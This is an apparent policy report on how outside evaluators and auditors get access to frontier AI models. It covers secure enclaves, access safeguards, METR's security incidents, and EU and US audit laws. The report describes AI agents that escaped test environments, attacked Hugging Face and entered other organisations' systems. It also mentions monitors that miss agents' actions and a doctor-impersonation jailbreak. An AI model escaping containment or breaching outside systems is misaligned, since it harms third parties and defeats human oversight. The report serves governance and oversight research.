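Black-box access carries a "high" rating for jailbreaks, even though the evaluator can only ask the model questions. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also leave out how bad a leak would be, whom it would hurt, and how much the access would improve the evaluation. A company can therefore use the matrix to choose safeguards, but not to decide whether access is worth granting.

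#### From a request to its safeguards

An evaluator might want a model's activations to check whether it recognises tests without saying so. This request falls under "Reading internals", for which the paper lists roughly the following safeguards.

| Threat | Rating | Developer's job | Shared job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | High | Keep the weights in protected hardware that allows no exports | Log sessions, screen staff, agree to destroy data afterwards |
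| Accidental exposure | High | Install tools that stop sensitive data leaving | Train staff, report incidents |
| Reconstruction | Medium | Limit the interface to the agreed task, review patterns of queries | Ban the collection of outputs for distillation |
| Jailbreak | Medium | Restrict access to the parts used in safety training | Limit the time, agree how to disclose weaknesses |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Set access by clearance or by the scope of the work | Vet the evaluator, report dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours |
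| Stolen credentials | Medium | Require hardware security keys, grant minimal permissions | Assess the evaluator's security before access begins |

The row combines activations, weights and architecture, although activations are much less dangerous to share. The "high" rating for theft comes mainly from the weights. If the developer runs the model itself and returns activations from one agreed layer, the evaluator gets what it asked for and most of that risk disappears. A company that cited the rating to refuse this request would be treating it as a request for the weights.

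The framework also has gaps. It marks persistent access as not applicable to this row, but an evaluator whose login still works after the project ends could keep reading, so the login should expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but their list of safeguards has no entry for manipulation. The closest is a recommendation, listed under jailbreaks, to confine fine-tuning to a sandbox.

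### Working on the developer's machines

The simplest way to keep files from leaving a company is to have evaluators work on site. The two researchers from METR and Redwood who tested OpenAI's internal monitoring worked under escort on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had deep access to internal code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff.

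OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators expected more openness in future evaluations. Keeping the devices on site protected the files, so the publication terms only had to cover what two people had learned. Protecting that knowledge can justify redactions, but it is a weak reason to hide that they were made.

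Remote access is cheaper and suits longer projects. The developer runs the model on its own servers and gives each evaluator an account that works only for the agreed task and expires on a set date. The evaluator logs in with a hardware key and does the analysis on those servers, and the system records each session. The system lets evaluators export only approved results, or only a limited amount of data.

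Invented round numbers can illustrate the effect of such a limit. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a thief limited to one gigabyte a day would need 2,000 days to copy it. If one layer produces 10,000 numbers for every token, a test of 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each produces 20 gigabytes of activations, which would take 20 days to export. But the evaluator could run a probe on the developer's server and export only one score per conversation, a few kilobytes in total. The limit protects the weights without stopping the evaluation, as long as the evaluator can run its own code there.

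A limit on data exports does little against distillation, because text takes up so little space. A million tokens of answers is about four megabytes, so an evaluator could export about 250 million tokens a day without reaching the limit. Protecting against this requires limiting queries or monitoring them, but monitoring shows the developer the evaluator's test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are especially weak at protecting evaluators' secrets.

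### Testing a model when neither side shows its data

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one to test a model without showing each other the weights or the questions:

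1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The enclave produces a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. If necessary, each side supplies a fake model or fake questions, so the other can write code that will work with the real ones.
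5. Each side uploads its secrets and code over an encrypted connection, and reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The code review causes a problem because the developer's code for running the model may itself be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out, so evaluators can be confident that the hidden code isn't copying their questions.

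OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes the software, PySyft, first tried the method with Anthropic and Britain's AISI in 2024. In place of real secrets, they used an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

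In August 2026 Google announced a trial that used real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the industry consortium MLCommons and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the questions or answers, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

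Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia, which makes the chips. They say the main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. They don't report the test scores, so the trial shows that the arrangement can work but not whether it changes a result.

The guarantee was also weaker than the design is meant to provide. Google's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI accepted the set-up without being able to check all of the code. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so AVERI had to trust Google, which owned both the model and the cloud, at a step meant to remove the need for trust. An outside verifier would fix this. Size is another obstacle, because the trial used a small model on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the largest models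 need many chips working together.

Enclaves can have ordinary security flaws too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit of a system that uses enclaves to run AI features on private messages. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough to let attackers bypass the privacy protections.

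Hiding the questions also prevents the developer from reviewing them for signs of distillation or misuse. This matters little when a well-known evaluator runs a fixed list of questions, but more when the model has no safeguards and the evaluator can ask anything. Limiting the number of queries would help, and so would having both sides approve the type of test in advance, which PySyft already requires for the code.

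In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop such methods with PySyft, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The reasons given for secrecy include national security and intellectual property. The announcement names no developer, model or deadline. A working version would let government testers test a company's model with classified questions without revealing them to the company.

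### Controls on people

An enclave can't protect what an evaluator learns from reading documents or talking to staff. A company that wants to limit leaks of that information has to control which evaluators it admits and where else they work.

A government security clearance comes with a background check and legal penalties for leaking. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified settings. But clearances take time, governments rarely give them to foreigners, and an evaluator who needs one depends on the government as well as the developer. Clearances are also designed to keep secrets from foreign states, and do less to stop someone from taking a job at a competing American company.

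Reuters reported that in the October 2026 talks, the companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch embedded teams. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying a document, or explain what the document means. But an observer in the room would defeat the purpose of the private interviews that METR has asked for. Staff at OpenAI may be especially wary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Observers could watch evaluators handle documents, then leave the room during interviews.

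Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would cut leaks, since an evaluator could not learn a training method at OpenAI while also discussing training with Anthropic. It would also stop evaluators from comparing companies. For example, an evaluator who finds that one company's monitors miss 3% of its agents' actions would know that this is poor, and that a better system is possible, if they had seen another company miss only 0.1%. Without that comparison, they would have to rely on the company's own account of what is achievable. METR's assessment of four companies drew on what each had told it about its internal use of AI agents.

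The effect of the bar depends on whether it applies to people or to organisations. METR had six staff at Anthropic when it signed its agreement with OpenAI, so a bar on organisations would have made it choose between the two companies. The six companies in the White House Accord would also need six different evaluators for each speciality, in a field that has few. A bar on individuals would let METR send different people to each company. Both teams could take the same measurements, and a colleague could compare the results without seeing the evidence behind them. The comparison would lose some detail, and both companies would have to agree to it.

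Barring evaluators from working for two companies at once also leaves a gap, because an evaluator could finish at one company on Friday and start at another on Monday with the same knowledge. A waiting period would close the gap, and it could be fairly short if the secrets soon go out of date, but a long one would be expensive for evaluators.

### METR's own security failures

Developers have reason to worry about evaluators' security. In August 2026 METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from earlier that year, and it considered both near misses.

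In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server through an app that AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a login, but a flaw silently disabled the requirement and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its API key, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits on public models.

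METR didn't notice sooner because its evaluations often use huge amounts of computing and produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR got no bill that might have revealed the problem and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or information.

In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers scanned its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff, using AI agents for much of the work. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts let outsiders read unpublished data. The site's database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but someone had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher reported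 the bug, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had tried the vulnerable service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data.

METR sorts its data into four categories: published material, unpublished work on public models, results and credentials from private models, and highly sensitive information such as training methods and release dates. It believes attackers reached nothing in the last two categories. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems, added spending alerts where it can, and tightened its rules on using personal machines. Several AI companies saw the disclosure before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response.

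In February, a month before the first incident, METR (2026) published an account of its extensive security measures. These included background checks, mock questioning to train staff to keep secrets, hardware keys for logging in, an approved list of software, and a log of security slips. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an auditor checks that an organisation's controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type II audit would check whether the controls work over several months, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

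A faulty login page and a database that contained the wrong data caused the two incidents. Nobody at METR passed a secret to a rival, so observers and bans on working for two companies would not have prevented either one. Developers could reduce the risk of such incidents by paying for evaluators' security audits and putting spending limits on the free access they provide.

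## Access and audits required by law

Secure servers and hardware keys make it safer for a developer to give an evaluator access, but the developer can still refuse unless the law requires it. Even then, depending on the law, the developer may be able to pick its auditor and redact the report before the public reads it.

The table compares the EU's rules, three American state laws and one federal bill. The EU has been able to enforce its AI Act against general-purpose models since August 2026, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and audits under Illinois's SB 315 start in 2028.

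| Law | Who gets access, and to what | Who picks the auditor | Who sees the result | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Officials and their experts: documents, and models with up to employee-level access | The European Commission | The Commission, and the company if it faces charges | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators: models, including versions with few safeguards | The company | The AI Office, through the company's report | None of its own |
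| California SB 53 | No outside evaluator | No audit | The public and the state read what the company writes | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside evaluator | No audit | The public and the state read what the company writes | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | A hired auditor: materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The company | The public and the state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
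| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | A hired auditor: materials, records, staff and systems | The company | The public and officials, with redactions | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | A licensed verifier: the same, on an ongoing basis | The company, from a licensed list | Federal officials in full, the public with redactions | $1 million per violation per day |

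For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, a first fine in Illinois would be at most about $1 million, or 13 minutes of revenue. The EU could fine the same company $1.2 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted a year could cost it $365 million.

### The European Union

The European Commission usually starts by requesting documents. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it ask a company for the records the Act requires the company to keep, and for any other information it needs to judge compliance. Each request includes a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

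If a company's answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Before evaluating a model, it must consult a board of member states, and it must give reasons for any request for access. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines for companies that refuse access or break the underlying rules.

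Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, gives the details. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the machines it runs on, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, which is more than METR's staff get at Anthropic.

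The Commission can also require a company to switch off logging of what evaluators do. This protects test questions but removes a record that would help trace a leak, so the Commission would be wise to keep its own log.

The Commission chooses the outside experts, either from a standing list or directly from its scientific panel. The company can object that an expert isn't independent but has no veto. When judging independence, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with that company or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. But if the Commission applied the rule strictly, few people who have tested an unreleased frontier model would be eligible, because METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all reached agreements with OpenAI in November.

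The AI Office's own staff are a limited substitute. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* says most of the panel's experts work in academia, which helps with independence, but few academics have handled a frontier model's weights.

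The Commission must not disclose business secrets it obtains in proceedings, so the public will probably learn less from an EU evaluation than officials do.

#### What the Code adds

The AI Act lets the European Commission investigate. For routine outside testing, companies can follow the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

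According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They should give the evaluators access to activations, gradients, word probabilities, chains of thought and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. Some of this access belongs to the highest of the three Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

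A company must use outside evaluators unless its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or it can't find an available evaluator after reasonable efforts. There are so few evaluators that a company could honestly meet the second condition if all of them were busy when it looked.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of these powers concerns the AI agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers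 of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since.

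Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's official position was that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position two days later.

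The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them. The Commission will probably answer that a company must assess and reduce the risks of developing its models, including during internal research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to do so. OpenAI has the stronger claim to the exemption, because most of its agents ran on a research model that it says it never meant to release. If the exemption covers that model, the EU's employee-level access would be weakest for models that only the developer uses.

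The Commission can use its powers before it opens proceedings, so it could already ask for the evidence OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood investigation, such as the exact prompt the agents received or the records from 19 July. Once it opens proceedings, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before it can impose a fine. In an emergency it can act sooner, and can keep a model off the European market on the basis of an apparent breach.

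An investigation would also cause political problems. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Disclosure without access in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), though advocates had pushed for audits (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

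Outsiders learn little from incident reporting if the law defines an incident narrowly. California's definition covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report, because it came from agents taking a test and injured nobody.

California's whistleblower protections may matter more to evaluators than its reporting rules. According to Wilson Sonsini, employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can sue a company that retaliates against them, and can recover their legal fees. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

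### Annual audits in Illinois

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois passed the first state law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, and the governor signed it in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. MultiState suggests the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

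The auditor checks whether the company met the law's requirements, which include following the company's own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether that framework is adequate. For example, if a framework requires added safeguards only when a model can take over a national power grid unaided, the company could pass its audit without adding them to a model that can shut down a hospital.

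The law gives the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to models. The company can insist that the auditor read the material on its premises without copying it or taking notes. These restrictions are reasonable for a file on training methods, but applying them to everything would make it hard to check a long report for contradictions.

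A company that fails to have an audit faces a fine, but the penalty section doesn't list refusing an auditor's request as a separate violation. To seek a fine for a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit done without the requested evidence doesn't count as an audit.

The independence rules are stricter than those in most of the private agreements. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The report must name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest. But the company can hire a different auditor the next year, so its auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

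The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. METR gives similar descriptions in its redaction statements, but here the company writes them. The state is entitled only to the redacted version.

The law also protects staff who warn the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues about dangers. It doesn't list auditors among these recipients, so an employee who tells an auditor that a monitor is broken would need protection from some other law.

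### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill relies mainly on private auditors rather than government testers such as CAISI.

It sets two levels of duty, based on a developer's revenue and AI development spending in the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor would also get access to staff and systems. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would need the same audit and also an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new under secretary in the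 Commerce Department.

The verifier's job is broader than the auditor's, because it must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. Its work covers models the company uses only internally, and it must report at least every six months. The process after each report would run roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the company at the same time.
2. Within 14 days the company tells the verifier what it will do about the problems.
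3. Within another seven days the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the under secretary its response, with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to both at once would prevent the kind of silent exit METR's 2026 pilot allowed. The government could also read the unredacted report and order a new assessment after an incident. State and federal officials could challenge a redaction they thought too broad, and the under secretary would have to decide within 30 days.

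If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company that defied a suspension order could face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

Companies would still choose their verifiers, but the bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had failed to act. But verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This might help persuade organisations to take on the work, but it means a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence.

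The standard would be hard to apply. Under it, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Evaluators have some ways to estimate whether a model can help make a weapon, but no agreed way to weigh that risk against the value of faster drug research or cheaper software.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. This would spare companies from following several overlapping sets of rules, but if the federal verifier were weak, there would be no state auditor to catch what it missed.

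### Assurance levels

A reader can't tell from a law requiring an "independent audit" how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditor sees and relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides, usually about one system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
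| AAL-2 | More non-public information about the whole company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence an auditor might need includes model internals, training processes, the company's use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Each higher assurance level requires more of this evidence. An Illinois auditor who only read documents would probably not reach AAL-2, because the documents are the company's own statements.

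AAL-4 is far off partly because outsiders depend on the company's own records, as the Hugging Face investigators did. To rule out deception, an auditor would need records that the company couldn't alter, such as logs that an outside party copied as the system produced them.

The levels would help with secrecy, since a company can publish "AAL-1" without revealing anything about its model. They would also help regulators reserve the few skilled auditors for the companies that need a deeper look, although each higher level would take more of the auditors' time. A company could still choose a lenient auditor, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and a body to inspect the auditors. They would model that body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accounting firms that audit American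 public companies.

They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each audit remains valid. An audit of a company's board might stay valid for a year, while an audit of a model should lapse when the company changes the model substantially.

### Auditors assigned by a common body

The most direct remedy for capture is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. A common body would collect fees from developers, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each company. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its law, so a state could collect auditors' pay the same way. The EU comes closest to this today because the Commission picks its own experts, but only for particular evaluations.

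The Gujarat experiment supports assigning auditors by lottery, but auditors there were easier to replace. Suppose ten organisations can test whether a model hides its intentions. If six have recent contracts with the company or its rivals, and two of the rest have no staff free, only two are left. A lottery between them is better than letting the company choose, but the company could work out who the two are and treat both well in advance.

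Random assignment would also spread secrets, because an auditor who worked at a different company every year would soon know the training methods of all of them. A better compromise would be a fixed term of perhaps three years, with no renewal and no dismissal except for misconduct. The auditor would have time to learn how the company works and nothing to gain from pleasing it. The common body would still need protection from industry and government, since whoever controlled it could send the strictest auditors to a disfavoured company.

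### Compulsory accident investigation

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates whether or not the airline invites it, and can subpoena evidence. It finds the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. The manufacturer and airline usually help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the analysis. Courts can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate.

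A similar body for AI could have examined everything that OpenAI kept out of the Hugging Face investigation and ordered the company to preserve the research model so that investigators could test it. The aviation board cannot release cockpit audio, but it publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI board could likewise decide which passages of a model's reasoning to publish, instead of leaving that to the developer.

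This proposal would need relatively few experts. The three Hugging Face investigators spent a combined 18 working days on site, or about 60 working days in total if they worked full time from the first visit to publication. At those rates, examining all 80 of the OpenAI incidents that California's attorney general counts would take about 7 to 22 people a year. A board could begin with the few worst incidents.

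Investigators are also less likely to be captured by a company if they don't depend on it for future access. But the government would need to pay them enough to compete with AI developers, and it might prefer not to investigate a company that supplies the government's intelligence agencies.

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as an accident. Under the Illinois law, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, so the Hugging Face attack might qualify, but the bill relies on a verifier chosen by the company for follow-up. A better trigger for an independent inquiry would be any agent entering an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage. Even then, investigators can only prevent similar accidents after the first, which could itself be catastrophic.

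### A shared store of evaluation results

A shared archive would let evaluators build on each other's work. It could hold full reports, test transcripts and incident records. The public might get summaries, and regulators could see everything. Approved researchers could analyze the underlying data without taking it away, as economists do with Census records.

No law yet creates such a store, but the FRONTIER Act already sets different levels of access. Federal officials could see full reports, state attorneys general could sign up to receive them, and the public would get redacted copies. The Act doesn't provide access for other evaluators, so if SecureBio found that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses when a user pretends to be a doctor, a verifier testing the same model for hacking would have no right to know that the trick worked.

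Of the four proposals, this one would make the best use of scarce auditors, because nobody would have to repeat an expensive test to learn the result. It would also make capture easier to spot. If an evaluator had softened its conclusion, others could read the transcripts and disagree in public. But they would need complete transcripts, which the developer would usually supply.

The serious difficulty is keeping the data secret. A thief who got into the central store could learn every company's weaknesses at once, and developers who saw the test questions could train on them. METR's accidental exposure of private model data shows how easily a file can end up in the wrong database. Keeping each company's data on its own servers and sending approved analyses to it, as the enclave trials did, would limit the damage. But a company could then delete or alter its own records, so someone outside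 would need to hold a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal changes.

### The case against compulsion

The simplest objection is cost. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act would pay for an annual audit as well as continuous verification. If this work took 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $10 million a year. A company that barely qualifies spends over $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the fees would be about 0.3% of that.

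The fees don't include the time of the few employees who can answer an auditor's questions, who are usually the people a company can least spare. Overlapping laws would take up more of their time. Illinois can partly avoid this by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal law instead of its own. No American audit rule requires a company to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. This limits the burden on the company, but a model could be on sale for months before anyone audits the decision to release it.

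A second objection is that mandatory access creates more places for secrets to leak. Today a company can refuse an evaluator with poor security, but it may not be able to refuse one sent by a government. The objection is strongest against the EU's power to ask for weights, because an American company might have to trust a foreign authority with its most valuable asset. However, the regulation requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and most questions about a model don't require a copy of its weights. The Commission must also check an expert's security before appointing them. The American rules let companies set their own restrictions, and under the FRONTIER Act the verifier would have to report any that limited its work.

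Compulsory rules can also go out of date before they take effect. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model this year with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, above the legal threshold of 10²⁶, and methods then become three times as efficient. Next year a competitor could train an equally dangerous model with about 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the law. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to review its thresholds every two years but allows them only to raise the numbers. They could exempt companies whose models had become ordinary, but could not lower the thresholds to cover smaller training runs that had become dangerous.

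Laws should grant lasting powers and leave the tests to a body that can change them. The EU regulation mostly does this, since the Commission specifies the access it wants in each decision. The FRONTIER Act does it for methods, because a verifier could lose its licence if its techniques became obsolete. Illinois law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which don't yet exist for frontier AI. This leaves room for standards to develop, but the first audits could be little more than paperwork reviews.

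Critics could also argue that compulsion would make companies less open, because a law can't order engineers to be helpful. A company that faces fines may route every question through its lawyers, whom Article 91 expressly allows to answer for it. That would be a loss if the law replaced voluntary arrangements, but none of these laws prevents a company from giving evaluators more than the minimum. The EU's experience so far also suggests that companies don't always volunteer enough. The AI Office had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic again about the summer's incidents, though both were free to send it whatever they liked.
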